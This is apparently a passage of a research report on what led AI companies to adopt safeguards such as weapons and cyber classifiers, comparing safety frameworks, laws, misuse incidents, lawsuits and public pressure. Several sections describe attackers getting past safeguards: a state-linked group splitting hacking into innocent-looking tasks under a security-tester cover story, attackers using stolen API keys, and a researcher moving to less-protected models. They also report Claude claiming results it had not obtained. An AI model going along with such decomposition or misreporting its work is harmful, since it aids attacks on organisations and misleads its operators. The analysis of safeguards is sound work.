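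Under the standard described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. The standard's criteria include layered defences, red-teaming, monitoring and quick repairs, but they don't name classifiers, which Anthropic chose as its main way of meeting the criteria.

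In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 that included classifiers on both prompts and answers. This was more than three months before the first Constitutional Classifiers paper and seven months before Anthropic relied on the method to meet ASL-3, so the policy was not a justification that Anthropic added afterwards.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The model had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tests for weapons work, including virus acquisition tasks. Some outside testers also reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. The first classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

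Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day. It showed smaller improvements on the same tests, and Anthropic left it under ASL-2. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still described Sonnet 4 as widely used and as the most capable of the company's models with only ASL-2 protections.

This comparison is the best evidence that the framework influenced the decision. Both models had the same owner and faced the same competitors and laws. If Anthropic had wanted classifiers mainly for publicity or to satisfy a regulator, it would have had little reason to omit them from a popular model. The threshold explains the difference well. Cost may have contributed, since classifiers add proportionally more to the price of a cheaper model, but Anthropic gave the capability results as its reason.

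### What "as a precaution" meant

Anthropic called its activation of ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 precautionary because it had not established that the model had reached the threshold. Its policy didn't require it to establish this before applying the protections. Until October 2024, the policy relied on tests specified in advance. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. According to Anthropic's explanation of the activation, the stricter protections applied if it couldn't make that case, so an inconclusive result was enough to trigger them.

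Anthropic had also largely decided on the safeguards before it had the final results for Opus 4, which supported the decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient, but it had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next flagship model whether or not the tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards ready in time, and it expected to learn from running them.

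Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was safe enough without them. Further study has since made this harder to show. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

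Under a precautionary rule, inconclusive tests are enough to require a safety measure, and the measure tends to stay in place. If Anthropic can't rule out danger from one model, it is unlikely to rule it out for a more capable successor. This helps explain how a temporary measure for one model became standard in how Anthropic serves its best models.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In biology, a model has High capability if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create a biological or chemical threat.

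In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach this level. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that he expected some successors to o3, the company's reasoning model at the time, to reach it (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). A month later, OpenAI applied the designation to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, as Anthropic had done with its own model.

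No single test result led OpenAI to adopt the safeguards. OpenAI found that its agent was better than earlier models at answering questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median expert. It was no better than its predecessors at troubleshooting virology experiments. It did better at research that required finding and combining obscure publications, correctly answering four of ten difficult biology questions of this type, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Specialists who tried the agent thought it could save people with laboratory experience days of research, but they also found errors that could set a less experienced person back by months.

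OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model past it, so a company that waited for one large jump before acting might never see one. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards.

The framework is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's safeguards than for Anthropic's. OpenAI reported in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it had already put early versions of its full biology safeguards on many models below the High threshold, including o3, although its own rule did not yet require them. It wanted to test its systems and improve its human review before it needed them, and it rejected waiting to see whether a biological attack happened. The approaching threshold may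 well have motivated this work, but general concern about misuse could have too.

OpenAI's cybersecurity designations followed the same pattern, but faster. ChatGPT agent was still below High in cybersecurity in July 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High, again as a precaution. In September 2026, less than fourteen months after the agent's result, it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the next level up. A company that starts building safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold has little time to finish them, so it has a practical reason to start early.

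### How binding is a self-made rule?

A framework can influence a company even if nobody outside can enforce it. Anthropic wrote that it had hoped its policy would act as an "internal forcing function". Staff who want a safeguard can point to a written launch requirement instead of arguing for the work each time. Anthropic credits the policy with the development of its classifiers. This account is self-serving, but the October 2024 plan supports it.

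However, the people bound by the rule can change it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The change didn't affect the classifiers, but it shows that a company can relax a requirement just before it has to meet it.

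Outsiders also find it hard to check compliance. *AI Safety Claims Analysis*, a website that examines companies' safety claims, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place for ChatGPT agent, and added that such a claim would be almost impossible to disprove from outside. Outsiders can miss lapses such as Anthropic's contractor platforms running without the biological classifiers for eleven months.

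### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy included a much more demanding commitment than running classifiers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on every leading developer. If a careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful determine how fast development goes, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also argued that some protections it had envisioned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and that governments had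 been slow to act. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic still makes a few promises to delay, but only for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would delay as long as necessary to make a strong safety case, unless it stopped believing that it had a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic would delay until it matched them. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily to delay.

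Some observers concluded that no such promise could be trusted. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it considered that appropriate. It had always been free to do so, and the old pledge had been valuable because it limited that freedom.

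The rewritten policy retains the classifiers and describes them more specifically than the old deployment criteria did. Anthropic plans to keep "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", whatever its competitors do. This wording is still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

Cost probably explains why the ASL-3 commitment survived and the commitment to pause didn't. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 alone at a reasonable cost, and its newest classifiers added only about 1% to the computing bill. The cost of a pause has no comparable limit, because the company loses sales every week and a competitor may use the time to take the lead. Companies seem to keep self-imposed rules they can afford and weaken those that threaten their competitive position.

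The framework still seems to have kept Anthropic using classifiers through their early stage, when they needed much more compute. When Anthropic committed itself to the ASL-3 standard, it didn't know that later classifiers would need so much less compute than its 2025 design. Voluntary delays also continued after Anthropic dropped the pledge. Less than two months later, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

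The framework also doesn't account for some of Anthropic's safeguards. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in sensitive settings, and automated research, but not hacking. Claude Fable 5 still launched with broad cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic assesses hacking in a separate document it wrote for regulators.

### What the European and American laws require

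The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. All of these providers must document their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data, though the Act relaxes some of the documentation duties for certain open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce serious risks to society, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft.

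The duty to reduce risks goes further than a duty to publish a plan, because a provider could publish an honest plan and still do too little. But the Act doesn't tell providers which safeguards to use. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, requires signatories to write a safety framework and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code lists filtering of training data, inputs and outputs as examples of suitable measures, but a provider could choose others.

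The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Opus 4 is one of them, so Anthropic installed its classifiers more than two years before the Act could require anything of that model.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Each developer chooses the safeguards in its framework, but it must follow the published framework or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 therefore turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, although a developer can amend its framework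 if it publishes the change and its reasons.

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other regulations. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. If the compliance framework commits Anthropic to running a classifier, the company could break the law by quietly switching it off. A commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy probably has less legal force.

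The compliance framework is also a clear example of a law's effect. Anthropic published it in the month before the deadline and states that it wrote the document to comply. It covers the same four risks that the European Code singles out: CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. No comparable evidence connects either law to the classifiers of 2025.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents but lets them choose their own safeguards. Illinois' SB 315 could not have caused the first classifiers, because the legislature that considered it convened in January 2025, three months after Anthropic published its plan.

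These laws could still affect later safeguards. The Fable 5 classifiers appeared after SB 53 and the European duties took effect, and both laws cover serious risks from hacking. But Anthropic described the classifiers as a condition for releasing the model safely, and neither law specifically required classifiers. The timing is consistent with legal pressure but is only weak evidence for it.

### Where filtering is a legal duty

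China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, make providers that offer these services to the public responsible for the content their systems produce. When a provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities.

A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), set numerical requirements for these duties. It calls for a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and for classifiers that screen training data and users' requests. A service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Providers use the document, which isn't itself a statute, in the security assessments that many of them must pass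 before offering a service to the public.

The limit on wrong refusals is unusual because it regulates part of the burden that safety measures place on users. The American and European laws set no comparable figure. In principle, a Chinese provider could fail its assessment by blocking too much as well as too little.

This is the clearest case of a law causing labs to adopt filters. The legal duty came first, it covers specific safeguards, and a provider that ignores it can lose access to the market. Filters for forbidden political speech also don't make a model more capable. But they are weak evidence about weapons classifiers elsewhere, because the document's list of risks begins with threats to the political order, and the state has its own strong interest in enforcing it. The case still shows that a government can get developers to adopt a method with no capability payoff.

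### Child sexual abuse material

Under a US law that predates today's chatbots, an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law explicitly does not require providers to search for such material, so a provider that never looked would have less to report.

Anthropic looks for abuse material on its own services by comparing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded image with databases of known material. This catches only images that someone has already identified, so Anthropic also uses a classifier to find new ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, about 84%, and the classifier for 2,018.

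The legal duty to report child sexual abuse material existed before Anthropic began scanning for it. The duty didn't compel Anthropic to scan, but it made scanning more useful because an organisation was already set up to receive the reports. Other parts of the law also encourage scanning, since possessing the material is a serious crime. The safeguard was easy to adopt because hash databases existed long before AI companies needed them, and a match with a known image rarely affects an innocent user.

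The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on content moderation for the parts of Claude's website that the act covers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the hash matching and classifiers that enforce the company's usage policy. The act doesn't impose a general duty to monitor users, and here too the law left the choice of methods to the company.

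### Which came first

| Date | Rule or promise | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China's rules on generative AI take effect | Filtering becomes a duty for public services in China |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy | |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force, with duties for these models a year away | |
| October 2024 | Anthropic publishes its plan for ASL-3 | |
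| May 2025 | | Anthropic releases Opus 4 with biological classifiers |
| June 2025 | | OpenAI discloses early biology safeguards on o3 |
| July 2025 | | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity |
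| June 2026 | | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with broader classifiers |
| August 2026 | European Commission can enforce the duties | |
| September 2026 | | OpenAI designates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | |

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their biological classifiers before any binding law in Europe or the United States could have required them. OpenAI's filter for weapons content in training data, already used for GPT-4o, also came before any such law. China's content filters came after a law that requires them, while detection of child abuse material came after a law that requires only reporting. The cybersecurity safeguards of 2026 came after the first American and European legal duties, but those duties let companies choose their methods.

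### Acting early in expectation of a law

A defender of the legal explanation can reply that companies prepare for a law before they have to comply with it. The AI Act had been in force for nine months when Anthropic released Opus 4, and the outline of its duties was public. Building a classifier early could save a company from a rushed and expensive effort later and persuade legislators that stricter rules were unnecessary.

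It is plausible that companies adopted some safeguards because they expected a law to require them, but this explanation could fit almost any safeguard that appears before a law, so it needs its own evidence. The best evidence would be internal documents showing that managers approved a classifier because they expected a particular legal requirement. Differences between markets would also help. If a company ran a safeguard only in Europe while a European law was approaching, the law would be the obvious explanation. However, Anthropic and OpenAI presented their biological safeguards as general protections for the models concerned.

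Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, even though strict American regulation was becoming less likely. In September 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and Anthropic published its plan for classifiers about two weeks later. In January 2025, the new US administration revoked the previous president's executive order on AI safety. This timing is evidence against expected American law as the main cause, though a company may finish a project even after one of its original reasons has faded. It is weaker evidence against European law, which stayed on schedule.

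Anthropic's pledge to pause fits the theory better. The company had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, governments would recognise the danger and help impose protections that no company could manage alone. When it dropped the pledge, it cited a political climate hostile to regulation. Expected government action may therefore have supported the most demanding promise in the policy, while the classifiers stayed in place without it.

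Anthropic also hoped from the start that other companies would adopt frameworks similar to its policy and that these would inform legislation. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A company that already pays for a safeguard has a commercial reason to want such laws, because they can impose the same cost on its competitors. Leike had argued that enforced standards were the solution for developers who feared losing customers to less careful rivals. The American laws have so far given Anthropic only part of that benefit, since they require its competitors to publish a framework but not to run a classifier.

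## Misuse, lawsuits and public criticism as causes of adoption

Companies also add safeguards, such as new filters, a few weeks after criminals misuse a model, a family sues, or newspapers report a scandal. These events may have prompted them, but large AI companies introduce safeguards so often that some will follow such events by chance.

Four facts help to show whether a harm led a company to adopt a safeguard: when the harm happened or became public, when the safeguard appeared, whether the company named the harm as its reason, and whether it had already planned the safeguard.

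Dates can rule out some explanations. A lawsuit can't have caused a safeguard that existed before anyone sued, although the fear of a lawsuit might have. But dates can't show what the company would have done if the harm had never happened. The safeguard may have been almost ready, or something else may have led to both the harm and the safeguard. A more capable model, for example, attracts more criminals and also gives its developer more reason to add protections. Company statements help little, because a company wants to look responsive after an incident and well prepared in court.

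### Hacking with Claude

The clearest case is from the summer of 2025, when a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks and steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to set ransoms, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the company banned the accounts and "in response to this case" began developing a classifier for this type of activity. The word "began" suggests that Anthropic had not already been building this classifier.

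A few weeks later, Anthropic found a more serious operation. In mid-September 2025, it detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. (Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.)

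The GTG-1002 operators split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, a cover story similar to the extortionist's. A classifier that scores a single exchange would find little to flag in such a task, and the group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. In response, Anthropic improved the cyber classifiers it already used and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks early, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

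Anthropic's next steps had more to do with its own models. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it added probes to detect misuse and said it might block traffic it identified as malicious. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted defenders to get the new capabilities before attackers did, and that it accepted some inconvenience to legitimate security researchers.

Opus 4.7 followed in April with safeguards that automatically blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes this as a trial on a less capable model before a wider release of Mythos-class models, and ITPro quotes Anthropic giving the same reason. The stated purpose was therefore to prepare for a later release, and neither article presents the blocking as a response to GTG-1002.

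The attacks probably still influenced what the filter blocks. Anthropic gives mass data theft and ransomware as examples of uses it always blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models, and the 2025 extortionist had stolen data on a large scale. However, the planned release of a stronger model seems to have determined when Anthropic introduced the filter.

### Why banning accounts isn't enough

Misuse continued after these changes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. In another, criminals stole data from about 200 customers of a single software company.

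Several of these groups used other people's access to Claude. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. Members of a criminal network switched to their victims' keys as soon as they found some. Banning an account does little to stop attackers who can move to another one, but a classifier checks each request regardless of who sends it. This kind of misuse gives a developer a practical reason to use classifiers as well as bans.

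None of the hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' safeguards. However, Fable 5 was on sale for only about a quarter of the period, which weakens the evidence that the safeguards prevented misuse.

The same report connects misuse to a filter for conventional weapons. Anthropic found six groups using Claude to work on weapons software, or on intelligence and purchasing for weapons programmes. One group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Existing safeguards had blocked many but not all of its requests. Anthropic says it used its findings to improve its safeguards and recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It doesn't give a launch date or say whether it had planned the classifiers before the investigations,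 so it is plausible but unproven that the misuse led to them.

Labs don't always respond to misuse with a new filter, even when it harms many people. Anthropic discovered that a Chinese studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other companies, but announced no new classifier for romantic deception. Individual exchanges looked like ordinary role-play, which many customers use legitimately, so a filter would have produced many false positives.

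### Biological weapons

By contrast, Anthropic adopted its classifiers for biological weapons before it published case studies of worrying biological use. It had planned the classifiers by October 2024 and introduced them in May 2025, before any known catastrophe involving an AI model. The first case studies followed sixteen months later.

In one of the five cases, an existing classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and they regained access to Claude within days of a ban.

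In another case, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had left Sonnet 4 without the stricter protections when it released Opus 4. Anthropic judged that these weaker models had provided little more than clerical help and some help with planning.

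Anthropic launched Fable 5 with much broader biology classifiers in June 2026, shortly after these discoveries. Anthropic said it made the change "out of an abundance of caution" because it could no longer show that its models were too weak to assist dangerous research. The investigations may have contributed, since the company also fed its findings into its safeguards, but it didn't present them as the main reason.

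Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In two of the cases, which involved toxins and venoms, the classifier let most of the work through by design because the same research could produce medicines. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably distinguish well-meaning users from others, and that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. The company had adopted the classifier as a precaution, and evidence from real use showed its limits.

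The difference between the two fields makes sense. A developer can learn from a data theft and improve its filter before the next one, but if it waited to learn from a biological attack, a great many people could die.

### The Raine lawsuit and parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant (Deseret News, 2025). His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had isolated him from his family and encouraged his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

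ChatGPT already had safeguards for such conversations, and it had given Raine links to expert help. A week after the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls. Parents would be able to link their account to their child's, turn off features, and receive a notification if the system detected acute distress (Yu, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*, 2025). Critics called the announcement a "vague promise" (Saudi Gazette, *OpenAI puts parental controls in ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September, 34 days after the suit.

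OpenAI also said it would route some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. In mid-September, it announced a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter rules if so, and it began rolling this out in January 2026. Both measures depend on classifiers, but for distress and age rather than weapons. Unlike Fable 5's fallback, the routing moves a flagged user to a model that may give a better answer and probably uses more compute, so it comes closer to a capability payoff than a weapons filter does.

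The timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit caused these changes. If OpenAI announced safety changes at random times, once a month on average, the chance of at least one announcement in the 34 days after any given event would be 1 − e^(−34/30), or about 68%. The chance of one within seven days, the gap between the suit and the first announcement, would be 21%. The content of the changes is stronger evidence, because the new controls addressed teenagers in distress, the same problem as the lawsuit.

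OpenAI may have started work on the controls before the lawsuit. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT protections after Florida teen’s suicide* reported that the features had been in development since earlier in 2025. The article wrongly places Raine in Florida, so its other details may also be unreliable. If the report is right, the suit could have brought the release forward or changed how OpenAI presented it, but it didn't start the project. In court, the claim could help OpenAI by suggesting that it took the danger seriously, or hurt it by raising the question of why the controls weren't available sooner.

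An earlier lawsuit could have prompted that development. In October 2024, a family sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with distinct personalities. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, Character.AI added parental controls in December. By the time the Raines sued OpenAI, a judge had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and allowed most of the claims against it to proceed. OpenAI's lawyers could have seen the risk, so the Character.AI case may have influenced OpenAI's plans before the Raines sued.

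Lawsuits do not explain weapons classifiers well, however. The Raines could identify a victim, a product and a long record of conversations. The kind of biological attack that Anthropic and OpenAI built their classifiers to prevent has not happened yet, so there is no comparable plaintiff.

### Grok and the images of real people

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The events then moved quickly:

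| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5th | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 7th | Britain's data protection regulator reports that it has contacted X and xAI |
| Week before the 14th | X limits image generation and editing to paying users |
| 12th | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14th | X announces restrictions for all users |
| 15th | Ofcom welcomes the restrictions but continues its investigation |

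Critics kept objecting after the limit to paying users, and some accused the company of making money from abuse. ThePrint reported that other countries were imposing their own bans. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Ofcom could impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue. On 14 January, before X announced the restrictions, the British prime minister told Parliament he had learned that X was acting to comply fully with the law.

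The restrictions came in two parts, which helps to separate the effects of law and public criticism. According to the company's statement, quoted by DW, the Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, while X would block the generation of such images only in places "where it's illegal". In *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*, The Media Leader understood the editing restriction to apply worldwide.

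The geographical block is strong evidence that law influenced the decision, because the company left the feature on where it was legal. A worldwide restriction on editing is harder to explain by British law alone. Public anger, worried advertisers or a wish to avoid managing different rules in every country could also have contributed. The regulators were responding to public complaints, so legal and public pressure can't be separated completely.

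There is no sign that X had planned the restrictions before the scandal. It tried a paywall first and added the other restrictions within about a week, which looks like improvisation. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, presented the problem as occasional "adversarial hacking" that the company would fix like any other bug. He also called British moves against the service an excuse for censorship. The case is a good example of outside pressure because it is hard to argue that the company's leaders wanted the safeguard anyway.

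The new measures were less complete than announced. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, noted reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. A company facing a scandal has an incentive to fix the most visible part first, and the measures reportedly covered Grok's public replies on X but not the separate Grok assistant.

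### How the cases compare

| Case | Harm or first public sign | Safeguard | Did the company name the harm? | Already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude | Summer 2025 | Anthropic starts a new classifier by August 2025 | Yes | No sign of it |
| GTG-1002 | September 2025 | Better cyber classifiers by November 2025 | Yes | Classifiers already existed |
| Biological weapons | No known catastrophe | Classifiers in May 2025 | No, it cited capability | Yes, by October 2024 |
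| Raine lawsuit | Death in April 2025, suit in August | Parental controls in September 2025 | News reports made the link | Reportedly in development |
| Grok images | January 2026 | Restrictions on 14 January 2026 | Partly, but it also cited the law | No sign of it |

Only the extortion case is clear on all four points, though the evidence is one company's account of starting a project. The Grok case is nearly as clear, and its sequence of events is public. In the GTG-1002 and Raine cases, the harm more plausibly led the company to improve or speed up something it already had or was building.

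A harm therefore seems most likely to lead a company to adopt a safety method when the company can identify it, outsiders know about it, and a filter can stop it without blocking much else. The company could identify the fake dating profiles, but a filter could not stop them without blocking much else.

### Complaints that loosen safeguards

Public criticism also pushes against adoption. After Anthropic introduced automatic blocking with Opus 4.7, users complained that it flagged ordinary programming, structural biology and prompts in Russian. SC Media (2026) reported more than 30 such complaints in April on Claude Code's GitHub page. That is a tiny number for a product of this size, but few users who encounter a false positive will report it publicly.

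Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets verified security professionals apply to have blocks lifted on work with both good and bad uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on work that is almost always malicious. Anthropic announced the programme together with Opus 4.7, so it had evidently expected the problem, and the complaints that followed can't have caused the programme. It expanded the programme to three levels of access in October, six months after those complaints (Anthropic, 2026). The complaints may have contributed to the expansion, and so may the wish to sell newer models to security companies.

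It is also unclear whether complaints led Anthropic to relax the cybersecurity filter for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 does, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the release as a response to some of the complaints about Fable. But Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. A model that is less useful to hackers needs a less sensitive filter, so Anthropic might have relaxed the filter even if nobody had complained.

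The loosening of Fable 5's biology filter is better evidence, since Anthropic acknowledged legitimate users' frustration when it explained the change. But the company only narrowed the classifier and kept blocking the most dangerous subjects. Complaints seem to influence where a company sets the boundary more than whether it runs a classifier. They also compete with other pressures. In July 2026, the US government's concern about one bypass led Anthropic to accept more false alarms in coding, which many of its customers care about most.

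### Customers, insurers and staff

There is little public evidence about pressure from business customers, though they are an obvious source of it. NopSec, a security company, announced in a blog post that it had joined Anthropic's verification programme. It praised the safeguards in general while advertising a service that they wouldn't interrupt. A vendor's blog post is weak evidence, but the position makes commercial sense, since a customer can support strict filters for everyone else and want an exemption for itself.

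There is slightly more reason to think that customers reward openness. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025) argued that Anthropic was gaining credibility with businesses by publishing its misuse reports. This is an analyst's opinion, unsupported by sales figures or interviews. There appears to be no public evidence that a large customer has made a purchase conditional on a weapons classifier.

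The evidence on insurers is weaker still. An insurer could charge a developer more, or refuse to cover certain claims, unless the developer installed particular safeguards. But insurance terms are usually confidential, and no public evidence seems to connect an insurer's demand to any of the safeguards discussed here.

Employees can press for safeguards internally, which outsiders rarely see, or resign in public. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Anthropic published its latest misuse report and described its stronger biology safeguards. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions both events and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public that autumn.

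The resignation can't have caused those safeguards, because Fable 5 had included them since June. The company could also hardly have compiled a report on eight months of investigations in two days. Besides, Coxon's complaint was about the speed of AI development, which a better filter would not slow.

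## Which developers went without these safeguards

Laws, safety frameworks and public criticism put more pressure on some AI developers than on others. If that pressure led labs to adopt safeguards, the developers under the most pressure should have the most safeguards. If the safeguards had a capability payoff instead, all developers would end up using them, as they did with RLHF, because every competitor wants a better model.

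The table below compares eight developers. It includes Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, because Z.ai publishes the weights of its best model, as DeepSeek and Mistral do. "Documented" means the developer or an outside tester has described the method in a released model or measured its effect. "Claimed" means the developer mentions the method without detail. "Not found" means neither the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) nor the company documents used for the other entries mention the method, though the company may still use it.

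| Developer | Classifiers | Circuit breakers | Adversarial training | Data filtering or unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Documented | Not found | Documented (prompt injection) | Claimed (filtering) |
| OpenAI | Documented | Not found | Documented (prompt injection) | Documented (filtering) |
| Google DeepMind | Documented | Not found | Documented (prompt injection) | Claimed (filtering) |
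| Meta | Claimed | Not found | Not found | Claimed (filtering) |
| xAI | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| DeepSeek | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Z.ai | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Mistral | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

xAI has the thinnest of the documented entries, since it relies on a model card that names the filtered subjects and reports the company's own tests. Meta's framework lists classifiers as one possible safeguard against cyberattacks. Meta also released Llama Guard for other developers, but that doesn't show what it runs on its own chatbot. DeepSeek and Z.ai have to filter content in their public services in China, so they probably run classifiers of some kind there.

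The last column may understate how common filtering is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that methods for keeping hazardous biological knowledge out of language models are common. That general statement isn't enough to determine any one company's entry.

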